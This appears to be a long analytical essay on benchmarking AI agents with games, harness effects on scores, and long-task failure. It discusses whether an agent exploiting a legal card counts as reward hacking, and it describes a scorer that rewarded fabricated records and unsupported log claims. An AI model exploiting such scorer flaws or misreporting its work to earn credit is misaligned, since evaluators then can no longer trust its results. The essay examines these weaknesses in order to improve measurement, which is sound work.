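The case against the ban is fairly strong. Playing the card was legal, and the best human player relied on it too. The agents were told to find out what scores points and then score as many as possible, and Astra did so. If the aim is to measure learning, the most powerful card in the game was arguably the most valuable thing to discover. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the score was meant to measure, and the answer differs between the benchmark's two aims. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the group's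 newsletter, called Astra's strategy "a creative way to break" the benchmark, while the benchmark's page calls it a legitimate approach.

Some of the disagreement is about when Astra understood the card. It might have seen the possibility while reading the card list, before playing. That would be impressive reasoning, but it would have little to do with practice. Or it might have noticed over several games that the card kept working. The same subtraction could distinguish these cases, since a model that spots the trick at once should do about as well with two playthroughs as with ten.

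The ban makes it harder to compare agents with humans. The human experiment ended before the ban, so the best human scored 21 out of 21 with the card available, and agents must now match that score without it. Comparisons among models are less affected, because the researchers reran Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 under the new rule, and several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card. The researchers also plan to keep testing new models with the card allowed, though those results won't appear on the leaderboard. Keeping both versions seems right, because it separates models that score far better with the card from those that play well either way.

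### Games with rules nobody has seen

An obscure game can still resemble others, so a model that has read about hundreds of card games starts with good guesses. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using 20 newly written text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules deliberately defy common sense, so general knowledge doesn't help the player discover them and may mislead it. In one game, the player gets promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard.

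The agent sees a description and a list of possible actions, picks an action, and reads the result. It plays each normal game five times and each of the five hardest games ten times. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same, so an agent that repeats a winning sequence of actions will fail.

Li and colleagues measure learning as the average score of the last few attempts minus the average score of the first few. They compare the last two attempts with the first two in games with five attempts, and the last three with the first three in games with ten. The table shows some of the results, rescaled so that scores from different games can be averaged. "Best" is the highest score in a series of attempts.

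| Player | Best | Average | Gain from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top three humans | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top human players still reach higher peaks than the agents, but this is true of only one person. The average peak of the best three people is slightly below that of Opus 5.5, which also has a higher average score than any of the human groups. The people in the table were chosen afterwards because they had the highest peaks, so their peak scores overstate how well people in general do. A fairer reading is that the best people and the best agents were about level, and the agents were more consistent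 from attempt to attempt.

People tried more varied sequences of actions than agents did and recovered from setbacks more often. Agents sometimes found a strategy that partly worked and stopped looking for a better one, much as the models in Earthborne Rangers stuck to one deck.

The best evidence that these games measure learning is a control in which the agent carried nothing over from one attempt to the next. Opus 5's gain was −5.1 in the control and 11.4 when it had a plain record of its earlier attempts. Kimi K3's gain was 0.3 in the control and 16.9 with the record. The models and games were the same in both conditions, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from what the agent remembered.

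The form of the memory also mattered. Besides the plain record, Li and colleagues tried four methods that condense experience into lessons, rules or procedures. For Kimi K3, the plain record beat three of them on every measure. It tied with the fourth on average score and beat it on the other measures. The results for Opus 5 were mixed. These methods risk preserving a wrong lesson. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent saw a combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many similar ones, including one that would have worked. Agents in Earthborne Rangers run the same risk because they depend on notes.

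Agents sometimes failed even after they had learned a game's rules. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, so it would have gotten full marks on an exam about the inn's rules. But it didn't plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere safe to sleep.

A third approach measures how much experience a player needs. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, records the number of actions an agent takes on each level and compares it with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than people did. The comparison covers only the levels that Astra completed, so it does not account for the levels Astra failed.

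### Games that models already know

Most games in the news are famous, and models have been trained on a great deal of writing about them. Slay the Spire, a popular video game in which players build a deck while climbing a tower, has years of strategy guides. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, models had struggled to win at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

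The rise probably came from the models getting better at using what they know during a long game, along with any extra training the companies did on games. Memorised strategy is a less likely explanation, because the guides were already available six months earlier, and scores on Earthborne Rangers, which has almost no guides, rose over much the same period. The gap between 90% and 20% also suggests that the standard advice is enough to win at the easy setting but far from enough at the hard one.

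### Twenty-seven hours in Minecraft

Minecraft players start with nothing in a world made of blocks, and the traditional way to finish the game is to kill the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run in which Google DeepMind gave four agents that goal in a newly generated world. It took them 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths to kill the dragon.

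Like the Factorio agents, these agents wrote short programs and read text in return, without seeing the game. They used Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. The library has commands for walking, digging, crafting and attacking, but it contains no plan for winning. Nobody assigned the agents roles or wrote a strategy for them. They talked in the game's chat and kept shared notes, and a fifth agent watched for cheating. At list prices, the four players' use of the model cost about $520.

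Finishing takes a chain of dependent steps. The team needed iron tools, then diamonds, then a portal to the Nether, an underworld where monsters carry the materials for a kind of magic eye. Twelve of these eyes open a portal to the End, the separate world where the dragon lives. The portal is in an underground stronghold that players have to find, and a thrown eye flies towards it. One agent threw two from different places and recorded their paths. Each path gives a line:

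position = starting point + t × direction

where t is the distance travelled. Solving for the point where the two lines cross gave an estimate 43 metres from the right room and 1.3 kilometres from the team's village.

Experienced players know this method, and the agents had probably learned it in training. Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini's training data contained a great deal about Minecraft, and that the run can't show how it would do in a game absent from that data. But turning the method into a working program that samples an eye's position every 50 milliseconds, in the middle of a day-long game, is still an achievement.

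The fight with the dragon is more revealing. Ten crystals on tall pillars keep healing it, and practically every guide to the game tells players to destroy them first. Gemini would very likely give the same advice if asked. Yet the team had the portal open after 13 hours and only began to deal with the crystals about eight hours later, when one agent pointed out why the dragon kept returning to full health and worked out how to reach the crystals by climbing on stacked dirt. By the end the dragon had killed the agents 69 times. The game tested whether the model would use what it knew at the right moment, which a question about the crystals would not have done.

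Finishing the game is strong evidence that current models can pursue a goal for more than a day and recover from a great many setbacks. No question test comes close to measuring this kind of ability. For example, when one agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, it and a teammate told a third agent where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and the third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Agents also corrected false reports, including their own.

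The result is weaker evidence that the agents played well. Over 27 hours, each of the four agents died roughly every 11 minutes, but a team that died only six times would have earned the same result. A Minecraft player who dies drops what they were carrying and reappears at their bed, and the agents sometimes died on purpose because it was the quickest way home. In a setting where mistakes are permanent, the same behaviour would have failed within minutes.

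The agents played on Easy difficulty and had information that human players lack, which made the game easier for them. Mineflayer reports blocks hidden behind solid rock and even the dragon's internal state, which the agents used to plan their attacks. The agents also had a web search tool but probably didn't use it, since they never referred to a web source in their in-game programs or chat. There was only one run, so we can't tell how often such a team would succeed.

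Human completion times don't help in judging an agent's result. The median player takes 45 hours to finish the main story, since most people aren't hurrying, and the record for a random world is under seven minutes, set by players who have practised for years.

### Do game scores and question scores agree?

Game scores would add little if they always ranked models in the same order as question scores. An Epoch AI chart plots each model's score on Earthborne Rangers against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A model above the trend line plays better than its index score would predict, and a model below it plays worse. The chart has no correlation figure, so it is more useful for spotting exceptions than for judging how closely the two scores agree.

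Learn2Play Bench offers another rough check, and its results only partly match the index. Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place on the index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart, and they are also the top two agents in Learn2Play by best score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the index, only four points behind Astra. But in Learn2Play, Sol comes eighth of 11 models, 15 points behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model. Either Sol is unusually bad at discovering hidden rules, or something about the test's harness didn't suit it. A single number for general ability hides such differences even without games. Lee found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering.

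Hopkins and colleagues remarked that their 2025 Factorio ranking of four leading developers' models resembled the ranking on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from real occupations, more than the rankings on exam-style tests. The resemblance could easily be chance, because four models can finish in only 24 different orders. Two unrelated tests will produce the same order about one time in 24, and a similar order much more often, so anyone who compares one ranking with several others will usually find one that looks similar. If the resemblance is real, it would suggest that building a factory has more in common with office work than with answering exam questions. What they share can't be mainly the long loop of acting and observing, because when GDPval came out, models had to produce each piece of work in one go.

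The small number of models also makes correlations uncertain. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.99. With 12 models, the interval is still 0.42 to 0.94. These intervals are too narrow because they assume the models are independent, and most come from a handful of companies that learn from the same research.

Benchmarks seem to agree more than they really do when the models tested span a couple of years. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate, even if one tests chemistry and the other tests card games. The models that depart from this trend are more informative. If the models that beat the trend on Earthborne Rangers also beat it on Learn2Play Bench, both probably measure an ability that the general index misses. If different models stand out each time, each game may be measuring little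 more than skill at that game.

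## Does the score belong to the model or to the software around it?

GPT-5.6 Sol's low rank in Learn2Play Bench depended a good deal on its harness. Li and colleagues ran all 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with models from any company, and Sol's average best score was 57.0, which placed it eighth. When they ran Sol on the same games in OpenAI's Codex, it scored 74.3, which would have placed it fourth.

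### What a harness decides

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness by three jobs: choosing what the model sees, carrying out its actions and ending the run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, split the work more finely, into six functions that include memory and recovery from errors. In games and 3D tools, five decisions matter most:

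- Which actions exist. In Factorio, an agent can join two machines with one command, while a human player has to lay the belt.
- What the agent sees. In an experiment on ten objects, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol four pictures of each target, with and without the camera positions. Adding the positions raised its Uni3D similarity from 0.70 to 0.84.
- What the agent remembers. The harness decides when to summarise old steps and whether the agent can keep notes.
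- What happens after an error. Restoring the Factorio map after a failed program was worth six points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- When the run stops. A lab-play run in Factorio lasts 128 steps. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark, the agent declares for itself when it thinks it has visited every required place.

Hopkins and colleagues had their Factorio agents write Python instead of using a mouse and a screen. This avoids thousands of clicks, but it makes the benchmark partly a test of programming, and in 2025 the stronger coding models scored higher. Each prompt also included a guide with code examples of common building patterns, so the models didn't have to work everything out from the list of commands.

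The Minecraft agents that killed the Ender Dragon used an add-on to the Mineflayer library that worked out walking routes for them. But Mineflayer also caused problems that ordinary players don't have. Nineteen minutes into the run, according to Faldor and colleagues, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the library's crafting, and a helper function with the workaround appears in 655 of the agents' 2,783 programs. More than half of the programs refer to a counter used to stop code left running after a program times out. So part of what the agents learned was how to handle Mineflayer, which is useful but isn't skill at Minecraft itself.

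The agents got no strategy for the game, but they had instructions to check the result of every action, record lessons for the team and save anything they would need after compaction. Those habits probably helped a lot over 27 hours.

*Mine Odyssey* gives its agents screenshots and lets them use the game's menus with a keyboard and mouse. A model could easily do well with one Minecraft interface and badly with another.

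In BlenderWorld, Fang and colleagues ran the two GPT models in Codex and the other 11 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Four of the 13 models, including the three that scored highest, therefore worked in their own company's software, while nine worked in a competitor's. It is unknown how much this affected the scores, because Fang and colleagues left comparisons between harnesses to future work. Their harness also included tools for finding and downloading ready-made 3D models and textures, and it is debatable whether downloading a good sofa shows that an agent can make one.

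Liu and colleagues' results give some indirect support to BlenderWorld's ranking. They ran every model in its own company's agent, and the five models that also appear in BlenderWorld finished in the same order when given full access to the target: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. But Kimi was almost level with Qwen when each ran in its own company's agent, and 14 points behind it in Claude Code. The tasks also differed, so this is only a hint that Claude Code may not have suited Kimi.

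### The same model in two harnesses

Li and colleagues compared harnesses directly for two models. The table uses the same measures as their main results.

| Model | Harness | Best | Average | Gain from practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 |

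Opus 5 scored higher in Claude Code than the newer Opus 5.5 did in OpenCode (80.1). Sol trailed Opus 5 by 17.5 points when both ran in OpenCode, but by 7.5 points when each ran in its own company's software.

The harness also changed what Sol seemed to be bad at. Li and colleagues ran the changing games both as designed and in a version that stayed the same from one attempt to the next. In OpenCode, Sol improved by 3.7 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 1.8 when it changed. In Codex, the figures were 2.5 and 2.7. Someone who saw only the OpenCode results might have concluded that Sol has trouble applying a rule to a new situation.

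Li and colleagues attribute the gains to companies training models in their own harnesses and adapting the harnesses to the models. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also left most reasoning settings at each program's or provider's defaults, so Sol may simply have used more reasoning in Codex.

### When to summarise

A single setting can matter nearly as much as a whole harness. In its Earthborne Rangers benchmark, Epoch AI tested five models with two compaction thresholds (the amount of text that triggers a summary). The lower was 250,000 tokens, and the higher was about 90% of the model's input limit, usually 880,000 tokens for GPT models and around 950,000 for the others.

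| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

One objective in the game is worth 4.8 points, so GPT-5.5 gained almost three objectives from earlier summaries and Fable 5 lost two and a half. A tester who used the higher threshold for both models would therefore find Fable 5 doing 25 points better relative to GPT-5.5 than a tester who used the lower one, even though each tester would have treated the models alike.

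Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 may have had trouble finding what it needed in several hundred thousand tokens of old moves, while Fable 5 could still use the details that a summary drops.

Epoch AI changed its policy three times in two months. It raised the threshold in July, and in August it began running each model at both settings and reporting the better result. In September it returned the threshold to 250,000 for every model except the Fable series, because running everything twice was expensive and only Fable had benefited much from the higher setting. The exception is sensible, but the leaderboard no longer uses one harness for all models, and a future model that also works better with late summaries would score too low.

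### What the auditors objected to

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version. The auditors praised the game itself and found one bug, which Epoch AI later fixed. They were much more critical of the benchmark as a test of learning. They thought that it "may measure continual learning" but weakened itself by "under-eliciting", which means drawing out less than the models can do. They made five suggestions:

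| Suggestion | Epoch AI's reply |
|---|---|
| Run agents without notes or without compaction, to see what each contributes | Yes, in part. The separate two-playthrough runs leave far less to note or summarise. Turning both off would be impractical. |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly, since contradictions and trivial anecdotes pile up | No. Keeping notes in order is an ability worth measuring. |
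| Allow many more playthroughs | No. Epoch AI tried 18 and saw little effect for the extra cost. |
| Warn agents before compaction, and time it to fall at natural breaks in the game | No. Coping with compaction is an ability worth measuring. |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | No, although the idea is "compelling". People who use these models on long tasks would normally have each company's own method. |

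The replies about notes and warnings are reasonable if the aim is to see how a model manages with little help, but they are harder to reconcile with the last reply. If each company's own service handles compaction, an agent's performance depends partly on the quality of that service, and the test can't separate the service's effect from the model's. Epoch AI more or less accepts this. It says that it prefers to measure how "models and the systems around them" perform out of the box, and that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models could learn.

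Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from learning by October, which supports Epoch AI on one point, that the set-up did not make learning impossible. Weaker models might still have scored higher with a different set-up. A high learning score is good evidence that a model can learn from notes, but a model that scores near zero may only have needed a reminder to tidy them.

### Evidence from coding tests

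Much more evidence exists for coding than for games. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the software around it changed, nearly all from tests of programming or command-line work. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is larger than the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six leading models in the standard harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a related test, Grok 4 rose from 58.6% to between 72% and 75% in a harness from its developer, xAI. More software isn't always better. When the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

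Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the cases can't show which part of a harness made the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or compaction. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the agent's work, detected loops and could return to saved states. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

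| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

Each model ranked first in one of the three harnesses. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than which leading model is used.

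The ratio depends heavily on the study's design, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They chose three models for their similar scores and built three harnesses to be very different. The ratio would have been much smaller with a weak model in the set, or without the minimal harness.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in ranking across nine comparisons (three pairs of models, each compared across three pairs of harnesses). If the models were equally good and every contest were a coin flip, the average would be 4.5 reversals, so the changes in ranking are weak evidence that different harnesses suit different models. The experiment is still good evidence that a better harness raises every model's score.

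Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *When Agents Fail* crossed four harnesses with four models and found that the best harness depended on both the model and the benchmark. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 AI research tasks and found that their ranking stayed the same across harnesses. Each model ran in Claude Code, OpenCode and its own company's harness. Changing the harness moved a model's best score in three attempts by at most 0.035. Its average changed somewhat more, so the harness seems to have affected consistency more than peak ability.

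The results may disagree because *Beyond Final Scores* tested only mature coding agents as harnesses, on the kind of work they were made for. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenCode and Codex are also mature and Sol's game scores still differed by 17 points between them. Perhaps harnesses tuned for programming vary more in performance when the task is a strange text game. Very few harness experiments use games or 3D tools, so it would be unwise to apply a figure from the coding tests to them.

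### A benchmark that needed no model

At the extreme, the harness does so much that the model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in ComtradeBench, a benchmark they had already published. The agent has to collect made-up trade records page by page from a simulated online service and submit a clean, complete set. The service sometimes returns errors, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals.

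On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

One cause was the harness, which retried failed requests, removed duplicates, dropped the totals, fetched all the pages and submitted the result. The simulated faults were supposed to make exactly these steps difficult, but the model only filled in a few blanks.

The other cause was the scorer, which never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It checked, for example, whether the number of records matched the number the agent had reported, and it gave credit if the agent wrote in the log that a retry had taken place. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, while correct records with a contradictory report lost 0.398. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

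Zhang, Motaali and colleagues call this combination a double measurement confound. To show that fixing only the harness or only the scorer wasn't enough, they ran seven models on the task with duplicate records, five times in the old harness and five times in a new one that left every decision to the model. They graded every run with both the old scorer and a new one, which gives 1 if the agent submitted all the true records and nothing else, and 0 if it submitted none of them.

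| Harness | Model | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | All seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| New | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| New | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| New | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| New | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A better scorer does not make results from the old harness more useful. All seven models submitted identical files, and the new scorer correctly gives them a perfect 1.000. Because the harness did the work, that score belongs to the harness.

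With the new harness and the old scorer, the models do differ, but the scores are misleading. GPT-5 gets 0.768 for a perfect set of records, while Llama gets 0.523 with no correct records. The old scorer also gives different scores to four models that all did the job perfectly.

The scores show which models did the work only when both repairs are in place. Even then, the top four tie because this task is too easy for them. Across five tasks with the new harness and scorer, Fable 5 averaged 0.974, while Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged between 0.92 and 0.94.

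Taking work away from the harness can also create a new problem. In the new harness, where Llama scored zero, the model has to write out the entire cleaned set of records itself. In an intermediate version, where the harness wrote out the set, Llama collected about 83% of the records. Its zero is therefore due to trouble copying and submitting a long list at least as much as to poor handling of faults.

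### Which decisions the model must make

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude from this that any benchmark must leave the model to make the decisions it claims to measure. If the harness makes some of them, the testers can either hand those decisions back to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system. The decisions must also make a difference. In the intermediate version, the model's only decision was whether to retry a failed request or skip it. Over 120 runs, no model skipped, so that choice couldn't reveal any difference between them.

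The Minecraft run meets this condition fairly well. Faldor and colleagues present it as evidence of planning and teamwork over more than a day, and the agents made their own plans, chose their own roles and wrote their own notes. The pathfinding add-on would matter only if someone cited the run to show that Gemini can find its way across difficult ground.

Factorio's lab-play mostly meets it too, although the automatic belts mean that passing takes less spatial skill than the finished factory suggests. Its main weakness is the scorer, which can count a chest full of plates as a working production line.

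Running a script with no model is an easy way to check any such benchmark. If the script scores nearly as well as the best models, the harness or the scorer needs fixing. Passing this check isn't enough, because even a harness that leaves every important decision to the model can suit some models better than others.

### One harness for all, or each model in its own

Some testers want every model to run in the same harness. If the prompts, tools and limits are identical, any reliable difference in score must come from the models, and anyone can repeat the test when a new model appears. Epoch AI has recommended this approach for coding tests, using a deliberately small harness called mini-SWE-agent.

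The usual objection to a common harness is that no harness is neutral. Any threshold for compaction would have favoured either GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, and OpenCode lowered Sol's score far more than Opus 5's. A common harness measures how well each model works in that harness, which isn't quite the same as how capable it is.

The alternative is to run each model in the software people use with it, as Liu and colleagues did and as Epoch AI does for compaction. This gives each model a fair chance to perform well. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that companies' models perform best in their own agent software, and Li and colleagues found the same for both models they tested. The results are also more useful to someone choosing an agent to furnish 3D rooms, because that person will be using the whole product.

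But the score then measures the whole product. If next year's score is ten points higher, the company may have improved the model, the harness or both. Companies also update their harnesses often. Even within BlenderWorld, 48 of MiniMax M3's tasks ran in a later version of Claude Code than the rest.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues would accept either testing all models in the same harness or testing several models in each of several harnesses. Either way, they want testers to publish a "harness card" that lists the tools, memory rules, retries, checks and limits. The smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses. They agree that customers always get a model and harness together, but reject the argument that this makes separating the two artificial, because a ranking of models is a claim about the models.

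The card takes almost no work to produce, and every benchmark should have one. A full grid is harder to justify when each run takes hours, but a partial one would answer most of the question. For example, Fang and colleagues could rerun 50 of BlenderWorld's 223 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code, and with Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max each in its own developer's agent. If the scores barely changed, readers could trust the existing ranking more.

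Until someone does that, testers should treat high and low scores differently. A high score in an unfamiliar harness is good evidence of ability, provided the harness left the important decisions to the model. If the score is low, testers should rerun the model in its own harness before concluding that it can't do the task.

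## Why do longer tasks fail more often, and what does that show?

Even in a harness that suits them, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. In Factorio's lab-play, they do far worse on products that take dozens of machines than on products that take two. A common explanation is that agents lose track of what they are doing in a long run. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that a falling success rate doesn't show this by itself, because it can have three causes:

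- The task has more steps. Each step may be no harder than before, but all of them have to go right. Researchers call this error compounding.
- The individual steps are harder. An advanced science pack involves oil, which an iron gear does not, and an agent might fail at oil refining even if someone else had built the rest of the factory.
- Earlier work makes later work harder. A chest that the agent placed an hour ago may stand where a belt now has to go, or thousands of lines of old output may distract the model.

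A short test can measure how hard a step is, and arithmetic can predict how the risk of failure compounds over many steps. Measuring how much an agent's earlier work harms its later performance requires a long test, and this is one of the best reasons to run one.

### A hundred chairs and a supply chain

Suppose one agent has to model 100 separate chairs in Blender, and another has to build a Factorio supply chain of 100 machines, each needing the output of the last. Peng and colleagues would say both tasks have a work exposure of 100, because each has 100 parts that must succeed and that a tester can check separately. But the dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of parts that rely on each other, is 1 for the chairs and 100 for the factory.

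If each part succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that everything succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, for both tasks. But the first agent still finishes 99 chairs on average. If one broken machine stops everything after it, the second agent gets only about 63 machines running on average, and the factory usually makes nothing useful.

The agent can also make parts of its work depend on each other when the task doesn't require it. If it models one chair and copies it 99 times, a mistake in the first chair appears in all 100.

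The number of actions is a poor guide to either quantity. One script can place 100 chairs, while GPT-4o mini spent 234 steps in Factorio asking for a reset. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a task's length by the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need.

### Predicting a long run from short ones

To separate compounding from the other causes, Peng and colleagues propose dividing a task into stages and testing the agent on each one from a correct starting point. If q_i is the chance that the agent passes stage i when all the earlier stages are already complete, the prediction for the whole task is:

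P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

A gear factory in Factorio has four stages: power, mining, smelting and assembly. The tester could prepare a saved game for each, so that the smelting test starts with working power and drills. Suppose the agent passes each test 80% of the time (an invented figure). Out of 100 full runs, 80 should get power, 64 should get as far as ore, 51 as far as plates and 41 as far as gears. This agent is fairly good at every stage and has no particular weakness on long tasks, but it would still fail the full task more often than it succeeds.

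Now suppose the agent succeeds in only 10% of full runs. Peng and colleagues summarise the gap with a number they call the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual of zero means the short tests predicted the full run correctly, and a positive residual means the full run went worse than predicted, in this case by a factor of about four.

A tester who also checks each stage during the full runs can split the residual by stage. Let r_i be the chance of passing stage i in a full run, among runs that passed all the earlier stages. The residual is then the sum of ln(q_i / r_i) over the stages.

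| Stage | From a saved game (q) | In a full run (r) | ln(q / r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 80% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Mining | 80% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Smelting | 80% | 45% | 0.58 |
| Assembly | 80% | 40% | 0.69 |

Nearly all of the gap appears at smelting and assembly, but the cause may be an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that placed its drills too close together to fit a furnace between them would pass the mining check but fail at smelting.

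Several causes could produce the same residual. The agent's own layout may have hindered its later work, or the long record of the run may have made its decisions worse. The saved games may also have made the short tests too easy, since they come with a tidy layout and specify what to build next. To distinguish these causes, the tester has to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's history but leaving its factory as it is.

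The estimate is also rough unless there are many runs. With 20 tests of each stage and 20 full runs, the standard error of this residual would be about 0.7, half the size of the residual. Most of that uncertainty comes from the full runs, only two of which succeeded.

### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

The product rule assumes that an agent cannot recover from a failed stage. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a seven-day Factorio run in which a destructive reset of the world cut Claude Sonnet 5's technologies from five to one. The agent recovered and went on to complete 24 of the game's 196 technologies. The rule would count such a run as lost at the reset, so it underestimates how often agents that are good at recovering will succeed.

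The rule also needs a fixed path. One agent may smelt ore beside the mine while another carries it to a central smelter, so they face different problems at the next stage. Even on one path, the starting points have to be compatible. If the saved game for assembly has plates arriving from the west, but the agent always builds its furnaces in the east, the test measures performance in a situation the agent would never reach in its own runs. For tasks like these, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how agents move between states, which requires far more data than multiplying four percentages.

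A subtler mistake is to multiply averages taken across tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the agent passes every stage on half of the maps and passes each stage 60% of the time on the other half. Its average for each stage is 80%, and multiplying those averages again gives 41%. But the agent completes all of the easy maps and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. The tester has to multiply the stage pass rates for each map first, then average the results across maps.

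BlenderWorld's results show how large this error can be, although its criteria are requirements rather than successive steps. GPT-6 Astra's average rubric score was 87.3, and a task has about 12 criteria. If that score is treated as the chance of meeting each criterion independently, Astra should have met all of them on about 20% of tasks (0.873^12), but it did so on 42%. For Claude Opus 5, the same calculation gives 8%, against an actual 26%. The actual rates were higher because failures were concentrated in certain tasks, leaving more tasks with none.

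### Fixing bugs in code the agent has already changed

The best evidence on inherited damage comes from software. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, and most chains contain three bugs. The bugs in a chain involve overlapping parts of the code, so each fix can affect the next.

Seven models worked through the chains under three conditions. In the first, each bug started from code that contained the project's official fixes for the earlier bugs. In the second, the agent built on its own earlier fixes but started a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it also kept the conversation. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the official code and 36.5% when they built on their own fixes. When they also kept the conversation, they fixed 36.9%, almost the same share.

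The table shows the results by position in the chain, for the version of the harness that summarises long conversations.

| Bug | Starting from official fixes | Starting from the agent's own fixes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 66.0% | 35.4% |
| Third | 68.4% | 20.6% |

The code agents inherited best explains why they did worse on later bugs. Those bugs were no harder in themselves, since agents did slightly better on them when the earlier code was correct. Conversation history from earlier bugs can't explain the fall either, because these agents started each bug with a new conversation.

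In the cases Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, agents had changed too little about nine times as often as they had changed too much. In one chain, the official fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed because it relied on the missing changes.

This isn't always the agent's fault. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on details that nobody could have worked out from the earlier bug reports. An agent's first fix may therefore be good but incompatible with the next test, so the 22-point fall somewhat overstates the harm from the agents' own mistakes.

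Chance inflates another of the paper's figures. In the harness with no summaries, models failed 663 times on later bugs, and in 318 of those cases the same model had fixed the bug when it started from the official code. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to the inherited code, but a model that fails once may succeed on a second try from the same code. The first bug in each chain starts from the same code in every condition, so comparing results on that bug across conditions would show how often this happens.

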